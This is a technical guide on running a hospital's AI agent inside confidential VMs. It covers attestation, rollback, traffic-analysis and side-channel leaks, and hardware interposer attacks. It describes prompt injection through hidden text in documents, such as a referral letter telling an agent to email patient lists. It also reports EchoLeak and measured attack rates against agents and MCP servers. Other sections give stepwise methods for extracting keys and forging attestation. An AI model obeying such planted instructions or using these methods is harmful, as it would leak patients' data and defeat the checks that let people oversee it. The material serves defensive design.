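The hospital needs only one GPU, so it has to know whether that GPU has spare capacity. If an ordinary GPU would be 80% busy at peak, a 17.5% loss of throughput would raise that to 97%, and requests would start to queue. The loss may be smaller in practice, because Qwen3-30B-A3B uses only about a tenth of its parameters for each token, and a dense 30-billion-parameter model has longer steps, which hide more of the delay.

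Staff would notice a modest slowdown. In Wang and colleagues' test, Qwen3 generated 50.2 tokens a second per request in ordinary mode and 43.85 in confidential mode. At those speeds, a task with ten steps of 500 tokens each would take 114 seconds to generate instead of 100. Without a GPU, it would take more than eight minutes. Before signing a contract, the hospital should run a day's worth of typical requests on the provider's confidential server and record both the median and the slowest response times, because Wang and colleagues' results do not cover the slowest responses.

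## Running agents inside a confidential VM

The hospital's virtual machine and GPU have passed attestation, and the hospital has released its keys. The agent can now read documents, call tools and store what it learns. Many of these actions send data across the boundary that the hardware protects.

### One task, from question to stored memory

A nurse asks an agent which patients on a blood thinner have missed a test. The agent finds the patients on the drug, asks the laboratory for their test dates, drafts letters, and saves a note that patient 4471 has moved house.

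| Step | What crosses the boundary | Who can read the content | What the host can still observe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse asks the question | The question, encrypted | The nurse and the agent | Time and size of the message |
| The agent searches its document index | Encrypted disk blocks | The agent | Which blocks the agent reads |
| The model plans the next action | The prompt, encrypted on its way to the GPU | The agent and the GPU | Time and size of the transfer |
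| The agent asks for test dates | Patient numbers, encrypted in transit | The laboratory's server | Destination, time and size |
| The browser looks up a testing guideline | Search terms, encrypted in transit | The website | Destination, time and size |
| The shell runs a script the model wrote | Nothing, unless the script opens a connection | The agent | Processor and memory activity |
| The agent saves its note | Encrypted disk blocks | The agent | Which blocks change |
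| The agent answers | Patients' names, encrypted | The nurse and the agent | Time and size of each piece |

The agent reaches the laboratory through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools that Anthropic introduced in 2024. Programs called tool servers carry out its requests. *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers* (2026) distinguishes local tool servers, which share a trust boundary with the application that calls them, from remote ones, which need the same security as any web service. A local tool server in the hospital's VM is hidden from the host, but a malicious one could attack the agent from inside the VM.

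### What carries over from protected inference

Most research on confidential AI protects inference, in which a user sends a prompt and a model answers. Forough and colleagues examined seven systems and found strongest evidence that they keep prompts and model weights secret during inference, and much weaker evidence that they protect stored memory, tool calls and messages between agents. None of the seven fully guarantees freshness, meaning that data is current and not an old copy replayed by an attacker. Only one directly protects agents' memory, and it needs a newer Arm design that the hospital's Intel or AMD server lacks.

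Forough and colleagues attribute the difference to how agents make decisions. In an ordinary web service, fixed code decides what to do and checks each caller's permissions. In an agent, the model decides what to do after reading instructions mixed with data, and the limits on its authority may exist only as text in the prompt.

Delegation between agents is also hard to verify. If the hospital's agent passes part of a task to a pharmacy's agent, attestation can identify the software at both ends, but no standard mechanism proves that the pharmacy's final action stayed within the nurse's request.

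### Instructions hidden in documents

Memory encryption does not protect an agent from malicious instructions in the text it reads, because a TEE "protects bytes, not meaning" (Mishra, 2026, *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind*). For example, a referral letter from an outside clinic might contain a line of white text telling the agent to email its patient list to a stranger. If the agent retrieves the letter in a normal search, the model may follow the instruction. In the 2025 EchoLeak attack, which Forough and colleagues describe, a single malicious email could make Microsoft Copilot leak data without any action by the user.

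The main defence is a separate program that checks each tool call against fixed rules, such as allowing email only to hospital addresses. The model cannot change these rules, so it cannot email the patient list to anyone outside the hospital. But hidden text could tell the agent to leave a patient out of its answer, which requires no forbidden call, so staff still have to check answers that affect treatment.

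### Code and tools loaded after measurement

The start-up measurement does not cover what the agent does after the guest starts. Within an hour, the agent may have installed a Python package, connected to a new tool server and run several scripts that the model wrote.

The hospital can put every tool it expects to need in the measured image and forbid other installations. If it must add a tool later, the guest can record the tool in a run-time register or virtual TPM. The hospital has no expected value to check a newly written script against, so it has to isolate the model's scripts by running them without network access, credentials or administrator rights. Forough and colleagues cite tests in which over 75% of malicious shell commands succeeded against agents that lacked this kind of isolation.

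*Framework for Continuous Remote Attestation*, a draft from the US research organisation MITRE, aims to extend checks to running software but acknowledges that continuous attestation "remains largely undefined".

### Outside services that read the data

The laboratory's server has to read the patient numbers to look up the tests. The guideline website doesn't need them, but a search for "warfarin testing, age 83, kidney failure" still reveals something about a patient to the website, because the connection's encryption protects the search only in transit.

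The hospital can limit the agent to a list of approved destinations and remove names and other identifying details from requests. It could also copy the guidelines into the agent's own index, so the agent does not have to search the web for them. None of these measures controls what an approved service does with the data it receives.

An outside service could run in its own TEE and prove to the agent which software handles the request. But Forough and colleagues point out that even an attested tool can return harmful instructions or false information. Attestation would help the hospital most when the hospital can inspect the service's code.

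### Old memories restored from disk

*Rollbaccine* (2025) explains why a guest may be unable to tell that the host has restored an old copy of its disk. A running guest can keep a record in memory of what it last wrote, but the host can erase that record by crashing the guest before restoring the disk. When the guest restarts, the old disk looks like the result of an ordinary crash.

Suppose that on Tuesday the agent saves its note that patient 4471 has moved. On Wednesday the host crashes the virtual machine and restores Monday's disk. The agent restarts and passes attestation because its software has not changed. It then sends a letter about the patient's treatment to the old address. Rollback can also defeat limits on repeated attempts. *Rollbaccine* gives the example of a program that stores its count of password guesses on disk. An attacker can get unlimited guesses by repeatedly restoring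 an earlier copy of the disk.

*Rollbaccine* notes that Google's, Microsoft's and Amazon's confidential products check disks for modifications. But every block in an old copy of a writable disk was once genuine, so the copy passes an integrity check unless something outside the disk records which version is current.

Confidential VMs have no built-in counter that can only go up, so they need a trusted party elsewhere to record the latest version of their saved data. The hospital can keep this record on its own premises, as it can for the document index's version. Each time the agent saves its memory, it sends the hospital a new version number and a hash of the saved data. When the agent restarts, it compares its disk with the hospital's latest entry and stops if they differ.

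*CVM-Store* (2026), a storage system for confidential VMs, groups writes into batches called epochs and registers each epoch with a trusted party, because contacting that party after every write would be slow. A host can still discard an epoch that the trusted party has not yet confirmed. In the stricter mode, the system holds back further changes until confirmation arrives, so a crash loses at most one epoch. A faster mode lets work continue without waiting but can lose two epochs.

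The agent should therefore wait for confirmation before doing anything that depends on a new memory, such as posting a letter. This makes the counter service a point of failure, because the agent cannot safely restart while the service is down.

### What encrypted traffic reveals

A model usually streams its answer, sending each token as soon as it is ready. Encryption hides the token but not its length. If a nurse asks whether a patient tested positive and the reply is a single word, "yes" produces a packet one byte longer than "no".

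This leak can also reveal much longer answers. According to *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026), Weiss and colleagues reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses from token lengths and inferred the topic of 53%. Another attack, Whisper Leak, used packet sizes and timing to infer the topics of prompts to 28 models.

Agents reveal more than chatbots because their tools create distinctive traffic. Zhang, Deng and colleagues (2025) found in *Exposing LLM User Privacy via Traffic Fingerprint Analysis* that a web search causes one burst of traffic for retrieval and another for the summary, while writing and running code causes a long, multi-step exchange. Their classifier distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy and identified which of 50 agents a person was using with 86.7% accuracy.

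Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, collected traffic from 60,000 exchanges with ten models. They identified the model with 97.7% accuracy and the type of prompt with 76.7% accuracy, compared with about 17% for guessing among the six types. They also identified which of ten kinds of task a team of agents was doing, with up to 90.7% accuracy. Traffic from a single agent was enough to detect the task.

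These figures may overstate how well a real attack would work. Pouryousef and colleagues trained their classifier on examples of every possible answer, and they captured the agent teams' traffic inside a single machine, without the noise of the internet. However, they withheld network addresses from the classifier, and a host can see those. A connection to the hospital's cancer registry is informative even if its timing reveals nothing.

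The hospital can send each answer in one piece and pad it to a standard size. At the 43.85 tokens a second that Wang and colleagues measured, a nurse would wait about 11 seconds before seeing any of a 500-token answer. The hospital can also route all tool calls through a gateway on its own premises, so the host sees only one destination. The host can still see how many calls the agent makes and how long a task takes. Hiding that requires dummy calls and deliberate delays, which are hard to justify for routine reminder letters.

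### Why everything in the VM shares its fate

The browser, the shell and the program that holds the laboratory password all run on the same guest kernel. An attacker who escapes from the browser and takes over that kernel gets the records, the prompts and the credentials, and can send work to the GPU. Separate accounts with limited rights make the escape harder, but an attacker can use a kernel flaw to bypass them.

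A hospital with several agents could give each one its own confidential VM, so that a break-in at one does not expose the others. It could also run them all in one VM and rely on software there to keep them apart. Bodea, Misono and colleagues (2025), in *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud*, compared the two approaches and built Omega, a system for running many agents in one SEV-SNP virtual machine with an H100 GPU:

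| | One confidential VM per agent | Many agents in one VM, with Omega |
|---|---|---|
| What separates the agents | The processor, and a separate kernel for each agent | Page tables that Omega's platform controls |
| Time to start an agent | About 18 seconds | About 0.1 seconds |
| Number of agents | About 500 on one AMD host | No such limit; memory and processor time decide |
| Memory in the researchers' test | 10.55 times as much as Omega | 1.54 GiB more than ordinary containers |
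| Messages between agents | Over an encrypted network connection | Through shared memory, 3–7 times faster |
| If an attacker takes over the shared platform | Exposes one agent | Exposes every agent |

The 18 seconds matter most when agents start on demand. Bodea and colleagues simulated 10,000 agents on 64 servers, using 12 hours of request data from Microsoft Azure. With one confidential VM per agent, the median request waited 1.8 seconds to start, and one in a hundred waited more than 38 seconds. With containers, which share one operating system, the median delay was half as long and the 99th-percentile delay was 22.5 times shorter. Omega's delays were close to those of containers.

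The hospital can avoid these delays by starting a few VMs in the morning and leaving them on. It should give separate VMs to agents with very different access, such as the records agent and a chatbot for the public. The separation would be incomplete if the agents shared a GPU. In Bodea and colleagues' version with one VM per agent, one additional VM ran the model for all the agents, so an attacker who took over that VM could read every agent's prompts.

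### How Omega controls its agents

Omega uses three of SEV-SNP's privilege levels:

- **Level 0** runs a small trusted monitor, which sets the memory permissions for the other levels and provides a virtual TPM.
- **Level 1** runs the platform that handles storage, the network and the GPU. It also runs the orchestrator, which starts agents and checks their actions.
- **Level 2** runs the agents and the model-serving software. Agents have no direct access to the network or disk and have to ask level 1 for everything.

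When an agent wants to call a tool or another agent, the orchestrator checks the request against a policy. For the hospital, one rule might look like this:

`allow :- endpointIs("laboratory") ∧ functionIs("read_results") ∧ le(numCalls("read_results"), 50)`

One rule lets the agent read laboratory results up to 50 times. Others can restrict a call's arguments or require a person's approval. Each call is checked against the rules outside the agent, so a misled model can't skip the check. The check took about 40 milliseconds per call, compared with 1.67 seconds for the model to answer a request.

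Omega also speeds up attestation by measuring each part only when it changes. Checking the platform took 8.3 seconds, the model 15.6, and the agent's software 1.6. The platform stores these results, so a later request needs only about 0.2 seconds to measure the new input and output. The user gets a report that ties the answer to the platform, GPU, model, agent and policy that produced it.

The researchers used Tamarin, a program for proving properties of security protocols, to show that a valid report can come only from a genuine Omega system. The proof assumes that AMD's and NVIDIA's attestation works correctly, and attacks such as Fabricked break that assumption.

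Omega keeps a log of each agent's launches, tool calls and policy decisions. It encrypts the entries and numbers them with a trusted counter, so the host cannot alter the log or restore an old version without being detected. The user receives the relevant entries along with the answer.

The threat model excludes physical attacks, side channels and denial of service. It also assumes that a component keeps behaving as measured once it has passed its check. That assumption is weak for the hospital's headless browser, which constantly reads pages from strangers who might exploit a bug in it.

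### What the Omega tests measured

Bodea and colleagues tested a prototype without the privilege-level isolation or the measured start-up, so their results do not show how well the complete design works. They estimated how much time the missing isolation would add by timing one switch between levels and back, about 0.01 milliseconds, and multiplying by the number of switches an agent would need. The result was at most 0.03% of the total time.

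In tasks on simulated websites, the Omega prototype took 5–20% less time per step than agents in separate confidential VMs. On average, it took 7% longer than agents in ordinary virtual machines and 36% longer than agents in containers. These figures exclude the time Omega spends on measurements.

The researchers also tested five kinds of attack that used hidden instructions, such as making the agent send a file of passwords to a stranger or buy an item twice. The attacks succeeded 90–100% of the time without a policy and never with one, although for one type of attack this depended on a person refusing to approve the action. The researchers knew each attack when they wrote the policy against it, so the result shows that the checks work but doesn't show whether a hospital would think of every rule it needs.

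Blocking an attack also did not put the agent fully back on course. The researchers counted how often each model made the correct tool call:

| Model | No attack | Attack, no policy | Attack, with policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT OSS 120B | 99% | 71.2% | 81% |
| Qwen3-32B | 87% | 63% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (8-billion-parameter version) | 76% | 18.3% | 27.3% |

Qwen3-32B, which is close in size to the hospital's model, failed to make the correct call 31% of the time under attack, even with the policy on. The hospital therefore needs an alert when the policy blocks a call, because the rest of that task may also be wrong.

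### Certificates for tool servers

Omega's orchestrator controls which tools an agent may call, but MCP gives the agent little basis for trusting the servers that provide them. *Breaking the Protocol* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) identifies three weaknesses in MCP's original specification. Servers declare their own capabilities without proof, they can insert text into the model's prompt as if the user had written it, and data from one server can influence what the agent asks another to do. In 847 attack scenarios with three models from 2024, attacks succeeded 26.4% of the time when tools connected directly and 52.8% when they used MCP.

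The AttestMCP extension requires each server to present a certificate that lists its permitted capabilities. It authenticates every message, labels text from servers, and asks the user before passing data between servers. The attack success rate fell to 12.4%. Most of the remaining attacks used hidden instructions in legitimate content.

AttestMCP does not use a TEE, although Forough and colleagues describe it as TEE-backed. An authority, such as the company behind the agent software, signs the certificates, and no chip measures the software on the server. The hospital would have to combine AttestMCP with hardware attestation to learn what the server is running.

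AttestMCP reduced the success rate of attacks that spread between servers to 8.7%, which is one of the best results but hard to interpret. An earlier test in the same paper reached 8.7% only by blocking all data flow between servers, which cut completed tasks from 94.2% to 61.8%. Asking the user first, as AttestMCP does by default, left 31.7% of attacks successful. AttestMCP's other protections may explain the difference, but the paper does not separate their effects. Maloyan and Namiot also assume that users read each request carefully, and they warn that many people may click "Allow" out of habit.

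*Attested Tool-Server Admission* (Metere, 2026) takes a simpler approach, an extension that leaves MCP itself unchanged. The user's software decides which servers to admit and which of their tools the agent may use. Software without the extension ignores these limits, so the hospital would have to ensure that its own agent enforces them.

### TRACE and evidence for outsiders

An auditor may want proof of how the agent handled records last month, without having to trust the hospital's own logs. TRACE (Trust, Runtime Attestation and Compliance Evidence) is a draft standard for this kind of proof. The security company OPAQUE developed it with AMD, Intel, Microsoft and the Technology Innovation Institute. The Linux Foundation (2026) announced in August that it would take over governance of TRACE.

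*TRACE v0.1* defines a signed record that includes:

- the model's name and a hash of its weights;
- the hardware platform and the software's measurement;
- a hash of the policy, and whether the system enforced it;
- the sensitivity of the data;
- a hash of the tool-call log and the number of calls;
- the verifier's verdict on the attestation evidence.

The hash lets an auditor confirm that nobody has altered the log, but the auditor needs the log itself to see which tools the agent called.

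The first software to produce these records is *cMCP*, a gateway that runs in a TEE. The agent sends its tool calls to the gateway, which checks them against the policy and allows, blocks or edits them. An ordinary policy program could do the same checks, but its operator could swap the policy and then restore the approved one before an audit. *cMCP* includes the policy's hash in its attestation.

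Siddique (2026) notes in *Verifiable Evidence at the MCP Boundary* that the record does not prove the policy was a good one and does not yet cover what the tool server did with the request. The gateway signs one record per session by default, so customers who want one per call have to configure it. Siddique, an executive at OPAQUE, also proposes keeping the record format open while companies charge for vouching for records, and acknowledges that this could concentrate power in a few firms.

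| Evidence | What it proves | What it does not prove |
|---|---|---|
| AttestMCP certificate | An authority approved this server for these capabilities | What software the server runs, or whether its answers are true |
| Omega report | Which platform, model, agent and policy produced an answer | That the answer is right, or that outside services kept the data private |
| TRACE record from *cMCP* | Which policy the gateway loaded and what it decided about the calls it received | That the agent made no calls outside the gateway |

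The hospital can deal with the last gap by blocking every outgoing connection from the agent except the one to the gateway. It should enforce this outside the agent's own account, because otherwise a script in the shell could remove the block. Omega and TRACE also depend on the processor's attestation keys staying secret. Siddique notes that researchers have used an interposer costing less than $1,000 to extract such keys from fully patched Intel and AMD systems.

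## Allowing for physical and side-channel attacks

The hospital's key service, gateway and audit records all rely on signatures from the server's hardware. Since 2025, researchers have extracted the keys used to make such signatures from fully updated servers, using equipment costing less than $1,000. Others have recovered users' prompts from a trust domain using only software, without breaking its encryption.

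### When equal data looks equal

TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. Suppose the agent reviews 40 patients' HIV tests and copies each result to the same place in memory. Someone recording the memory traffic sees one ciphertext 37 times and another three times. They cannot decrypt either, but the rare one probably means "positive". If they also know the order in which the agent reviews the patients, they can tell which three patients it refers to.

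The same method can recover a signing key. ECDSA, a common signature method, starts by picking a fresh secret number k and multiplying a point on a curve by it. To save time, software splits k into short pieces and looks up a prepared result for each piece. With four-bit pieces there are only 16 possible results. An attacker who has recorded the ciphertext of each one can watch which appears at every step and read off k four bits at a time. The finished signature contains two public numbers, r and s, where

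s = (h + r·x) / k (mod n)

Here h is the hash of the signed document, n is a public constant and x is the private key. Once the attacker knows k, x is the only unknown, so the attacker can compute the private key from a single signature.

### When old data still decrypts

The second weakness is missing freshness. An attacker can exploit it by stopping a write from reaching memory, without reading or forging anything. If the ten o'clock update to the allergy list never arrives, the nine o'clock list stays in memory, and its owner bit and checksum still match.

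*CacheWarp* achieved this in software on SEV-SNP. A hostile hypervisor interrupted the guest at a chosen moment and made the processor discard modified cache data before it was written to memory, so the guest went back to the old values. Processor makers can fix a software attack like this one, but they have more trouble with an interposer because it sits on the wires outside the chip.

### The interposers get cheaper

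| Attack | Disclosed | Cost | What the attacker does | Platforms affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM | December 2024 | About $10 | Makes a memory module misreport its size | SEV-SNP |
| Battering RAM | Autumn 2025 | Under $50 | Redirects memory addresses while the server runs | SGX and SEV-SNP with DDR4 memory |
| WireTap | Autumn 2025 | About $1,000 | Records memory traffic | SGX with DDR4 |
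| TEE.fail | October 2025 | Under $1,000 | Records memory traffic | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 |
| DDRop | September 2026 | $159 in parts | Drops writes to memory | SGX, TDX and SEV-SNP with DDR5 |

BadRAM, which needed no interposer, used a memory module that reported more capacity than it had. This gave the same memory cell two addresses, and the host could reach a guest's page through the second one. Intel and AMD responded with checks at start-up, which Battering RAM evaded by creating the duplicate addresses only after the server had started. According to Keysight (2025), a maker of electronic test equipment, Battering RAM let an attacker read and write SGX enclave memory and falsify attestation on SEV-SNP.

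WireTap only observed memory traffic. It built a dictionary of ciphertexts, as in the HIV example, and used it to attack SGX's attestation keys. *TEE.fail* (2025) points out that both attacks were specific to Intel's third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory, which predate TDX. For a few weeks, tenants on newer hardware could assume the attacks did not affect them.

### TEE.fail

*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, recorded the traffic of DDR5 memory, which current servers use, with second-hand equipment and simple soldering tools. Earlier work had put the cost of such a set-up at about $170,000. Intel lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeons and Xeon 6 as affected, and the paper also describes attacks on AMD's Zen 5.

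The interposer could monitor only one memory channel, and an Intel server needs at least 16 to turn on TDX. To work around this, the researchers used their control of the host's operating system to place the memory they wanted on the monitored channel, force data out of the processor's caches, and pause the target at the right moments. The attack therefore requires control of the host's software as well as physical access to the machine.

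Chuang and colleagues mainly targeted the enclave that certifies the quoting enclave's key, the second enclave in Intel's chain of signatures. They extracted the certifying enclave's own key from a server that Intel's service rated as fully up to date. They could then certify their own attestation keys and sign any quote they liked.

On AMD's Zen 5, the researchers extracted signing keys from OpenSSL, a widely used encryption library, while it ran inside a confidential VM. Ciphertext hiding was on, but it only stops software from reading the ciphertext. OpenSSL's code was also constant-time, meaning its running time and the addresses it accesses do not depend on the secret. However, the values it writes can still repeat, and deterministic encryption reveals when they do.

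### One key can vouch for any number of machines

Suppose an attacker has extracted a key from one Intel server, which could be a machine they bought themselves. An administrator at the hospital's provider gets hold of the key and uses it like this:

1. The administrator starts the hospital's agent in an ordinary virtual machine, where the host can read all the memory.
2. The hospital's verifier sends its challenge. The administrator's software creates a key pair and writes a quote that contains the expected measurements, the challenge and the new public key.
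3. The software signs the quote with an attestation key that the stolen key has certified. The signatures lead to Intel's root certificate, the version numbers are current and the debug setting is off.
4. The hospital's key service sends the disk key, encrypted with the administrator's public key.

Tying the report to the TLS connection does not help, because the fake guest really is at the other end. The administrator never touched the hospital's server, so a stolen attestation key removes much of the difference between an administrator and a technician with physical access.

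If the virtual machine's attestation is forged, the GPU's attestation is no longer reliable either. A confidential GPU's report shows that the GPU is genuine, but the hospital relies on attested software in the guest to show that the agent is using that GPU. A fake guest with a forged quote can present a real report from a GPU somewhere else and run the model on an unprotected one. Chuang and colleagues did this with dstack, a toolkit for running software containers in trust domains. In a statement quoted by The Hacker News, the researchers said they could read a customer's data and return wrong output while "still faking a successfully completed attestation process".

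An attack does more damage when many machines share a secret. Secret Network, a blockchain that runs private contracts in SGX enclaves, gives every validating node the same master key. Chuang and colleagues extracted one node's private key with the interposer and used it to obtain the master key, without using the node's attestation keys. Secret Network replied that no data or funds were at risk and that it had already introduced mitigations after WireTap. The hospital should give each virtual machine its own disk key and credentials, so one compromised server exposes only what that server needed.

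### DDRop

TEE.fail could read secrets but not alter a guest, and its equipment had to slow the memory down, which an attentive operator might notice. DDRop can alter a guest, and the board De Meulemeester and colleagues built for it runs at full DDR5 speed. An attacker can install the board in a single visit lasting minutes, then do everything else in software, provided they control the hypervisor and BIOS. The parts cost $159 per system in a batch of ten, excluding labour and development.

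The board makes a memory module discard a write and prevents the processor from learning about it. On TDX, the researchers used this against the secure page table, which only the TDX module may change:

1. The attacker starts a trust domain of their own and leaves prepared data in a page of memory.
2. The hypervisor asks the TDX module to make that page part of the domain's secure page table. The module clears the page first, but the interposer drops those writes.
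3. The prepared data survives and now serves as page table entries. The attacker's domain can use them to reach any page in the server's memory.
4. The attacker's domain overwrites the control record of the hospital's domain. The two domains have different keys, so the new data decrypts to noise, and each attempt has a 50% chance of turning on the debug setting.
5. The hypervisor uses the debug functions to copy the hospital's memory, then puts the original control record back.

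If the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of five succeeds is about 97%. After the attacker restores the record, a new attestation report shows debugging off, so the hospital would not detect the attack by repeating its check.

The attacker can also overwrite their own domain's launch measurement with that of the hospital's agent. The TDX module then signs a report that identifies the malicious software as the agent. Unlike a stolen key, this attack works only on a server with the interposer installed.

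According to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026), this was the first interposer attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system. TDX's optional cryptographic integrity mode would have stopped part of it:

| Attack | Logical integrity (default) | Cryptographic integrity |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising repeated ciphertext, as in TEE.fail | Does not prevent | Does not prevent |
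| Giving memory a second address, as in Battering RAM | Does not prevent | Adds protection |
| Turning on debugging in another tenant's domain with DDRop | Does not prevent | Prevents |
| Forging the measurement of the attacker's own domain with DDRop | Does not prevent | Does not prevent |

Neither mode detects the forged measurement, because the attacker's domain changes its own record with its own key, which produces a valid checksum. Intel (2025) says fifth-generation Xeon and Xeon 6 processors offer the stronger mode. That mode is still worth asking for because it protects the agent's memory from a neighbour with an interposer, but it does not make attestation trustworthy on a server that someone has tampered with.

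### Whose job is physical security?

Intel and AMD do not intend to fix these attacks. Intel did not issue a CVE for WireTap or Battering RAM because it never claimed that its memory encryption provides integrity or replay protection against physical attackers, and it said TEE.fail did not change that position. In *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), AMD likewise rules out mitigations because physical attacks are outside SEV-SNP's scope.

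In *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2025) accepts that the attacks need physical access but replies that this is "exactly the threat model secure enclaves are supposed to secure against". De Meulemeester and colleagues also argue that the technology is meant to protect data even from the cloud provider, which owns the building. They list people who could install an interposer, including a rogue technician, someone who handles the server during shipping, and an official with legal power to demand access.

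Chuang and colleagues direct much of their criticism at those who deploy TEEs. Vendors design server TEEs for data centres and rely on the operator for physical security. But some blockchain networks let anyone join with a home server that passes attestation, which gives physical control of the hardware to the person whose access the TEE is supposed to restrict.

Intel published this limit in 2021, so it has not gone back on a promise. But the exclusion was easier to accept when an attack seemed to need a laboratory, and the parts are now inexpensive. The lack of a CVE also matters in practice, because the hospital's verifier can reject a server with outdated firmware but cannot use a version number to detect an interposer.

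If the hospital accepts the vendors' position, it has to trust the provider's buildings and staff. The confidential VM still protects it against remote intruders, other tenants, and employees without physical access to the hardware. The hospital can strengthen this protection by requiring that nobody at the provider has both administrator rights on the hypervisor and access to the server room, because the TEE.fail and DDRop attacks require both.

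If the attacker is the provider, or a government that can compel it, the hospital has to run the agent on hardware in a room the hospital controls.

### What host software can observe

A side channel is an indirect signal, such as timing, that reveals something about a secret. The host can use one without an interposer because it shares the processor with the guest and still manages the guest's memory.

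| Side channel | What the host does | Level of detail |
|---|---|---|
| Page faults | Blocks a page and waits for the guest to need it | 4,096 bytes |
| Caches | Measures whether the guest recently used some data | 64 bytes |
| Single-stepping | Interrupts the guest after every instruction | One instruction |
| Ciphertext (only on SEV-SNP without ciphertext hiding) | Watches encrypted memory for repeated values | 16 bytes |

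These methods are stronger in combination. For example, single-stepping lets the host measure the cache after each step. Intel added a defence to TDX module version 1.5.06 that stopped every known way of single-stepping a trust domain. *TDXploit* describes how to predict that defence's behaviour by observing it from a trust domain the attacker controls. The resulting attack stepped through a guest with more than 99.99% accuracy, which was higher than without the defence.

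### Recovering prompts from a trust domain

In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) combined page faults and cache measurements to read prompts sent to a language model inside TDX. They attacked the tokenizer, the program that turns text into the numbers a model works with, rather than the model's calculations.

A tokenizer has a large table of words and word fragments. To find an entry quickly, it uses a hash of the text to pick one of thousands of short lists, then searches that list in order until it finds a match. In the researchers' example, "Hello" belongs to list 2,813, so the tokenizer checks the entry for "PAINT", then the one for "Hello", and stops. The table is encrypted, but the host can see which parts of it the tokenizer accesses. Anyone who knows the table's layout can work out the words from those locations.

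The host first has to find the table in the guest's memory. For Llama 3.2, the table's 128,256 entries took up 2,175 pages. The researchers found these pages by sending about 4,000 test prompts made of repeated words and watching which pages became busy. The search took about six hours and slowed the model about tenfold. The layout then stayed the same until the program restarted.

After that, the host needed to watch each prompt only once. The researchers tested 500 single-sentence questions on small versions of two models, running on the processor with the llama.cpp serving software. They scored each recovered prompt by its edit distance, the number of characters one would have to add, remove or change to get the original:

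similarity = 1 − (edit distance / length of the longer text)

Recovering "penicillin" as "penicilin" takes one correction in ten characters, so it would score 90%.

| Measure | Llama 3.2 (1B) | Gemma 3 (1B) |
|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 91.5% | 94.2% |
| Perfectly recovered prompts, out of 500 | 287 | 316 |
| US Social Security numbers recovered | 90.8% | 99.8% |
| Complete credit card details recovered | 79.2% | 93.6% |
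| Time to tokenize a prompt under observation | 62.1 ms | 346 ms |

The last three kinds of result matter most to the hospital. The personal details came from a second test with 500 invented profiles, which showed that the attack can pick exact numbers out of a longer text. A user would hardly notice the delay.

A confidential GPU does not prevent this, because the tokenizer normally runs on the main processor. The hospital's rented GPU would protect the model's calculations, but the host would have read the nurse's question a few milliseconds before they began. Encrypting the weights does not help either, since the attacker needs only the vocabulary, and most models built on a public model keep that model's vocabulary.

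Some conditions favoured the researchers. The trust domain had one virtual processor and ran little besides the model, the test server's processors ran at fixed speeds, and the accuracy figures assume that the host had already found the table. A real host would also have to get its test prompts into the hospital's agent, which accepts questions only from staff. It might do this through a web page that the agent reads, but thousands of strange prompts and a tenfold slowdown should attract attention. Restarting the serving software every few hours would force the host to find the table again, although the researchers also describe quicker ways to do this.

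### Which weights a model reads

*SparSEEty* (Jo, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs no test prompts. It targets PowerInfer, a serving program that saves time by skipping part of the model. Many of a model's neurons produce zero for any given token, and PowerInfer does not read the weights that would only be multiplied by those zeros, so the weights it reads depend on the text.

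The host located each neuron's weights in memory by tracking the guest's disk reads as it loaded the model and the memory pages it requested next. It then used page faults to record which neurons were active for each token. To turn the record into text, the researchers ran their own copy of the model and tried likely next words in order until one produced the same pattern.

The attack recovered prompts and answers by monitoring 100 neurons in the first layer. The recovered text scored above 0.95 on BLEU, which measures how closely two texts match, with a maximum of 1. Monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7–7.2%. The attack still worked when the owner had adapted the model with private changes, but it required monitoring 400 neurons.

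Jo and colleagues assume that the attacker has the original weights and that the model runs on the processor, so the attack does not apply directly to the hospital's GPU. But if the hospital ever moves a smaller model onto the processor to save money, it should avoid software that skips weights depending on the input, because of this attack.

### Leaks that vendors do fix

Some leaks fall outside Intel's and AMD's exclusions. Skyfall, disclosed in November 2026, affects AMD processors, which use a short hash of an address to quickly guess where its data is in the cache. *SKYFALL* explains that an address in protected memory can share a hash with one the attacker chooses, causing the processor to briefly use the wrong data and leave traces of it.

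The researchers used their hypervisor to make a confidential VM fail to start. By then the processor had copied part of the VM's saved registers into the cache, and it did not remove them. The Hacker News reports that the team recovered a disk-encryption key from a test VM this way. They had changed the VM's kernel to pause while the key was in the registers, but say that a real attacker could single-step the VM to the same point.

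AMD assigned this flaw a CVE, released microcode dated 12 August, and planned platform firmware for November. It reacted differently to the Intel attack, and AMD's *TDXRay* classes all those techniques as known and out of scope. Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) says that software inside the guest can prevent the attack by following Intel's guidance, which is essentially to keep memory accesses from depending on secrets. The hospital can fix a leak like Skyfall by installing patches, but it has to deal with the others in its own software.

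### What the defences can do

| Defence | Key stolen from a server elsewhere | Interposer in the hospital's server | Host software watching page faults or caches |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of approved processors | Stops it, unless the server is on the list | No effect | No effect |
| Physical controls at the provider | No effect | Makes it harder | No effect |
| Key revocation | Works once someone reports the theft | Works only after discovery | No effect |
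| Constant-time code | No effect | Little effect | Protects the code that uses it |
| Memory encryption with freshness | Blocks the known ways to steal keys | Blocks the known attacks | No effect |

**Proof of location.** A quote identifies the server whose key signed it. If the provider gives the hospital a list of the processors in its guarded data centres, the verifier can reject quotes from any other processor, even if the key is valid. Chuang and colleagues report that several blockchain projects are adopting such lists, or services that confirm a machine is in a known cloud. Intel also suggests that providers show which platform certificates they hold. On AMD, the hospital should insist on reports signed with the VCEK, since the VLEK does not identify the chip. This is the cheapest defence against a stolen key, and the hospital should use it. However, the hospital has to trust the provider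 about where the machines are, and the defence fails if someone extracts a key from a listed machine.

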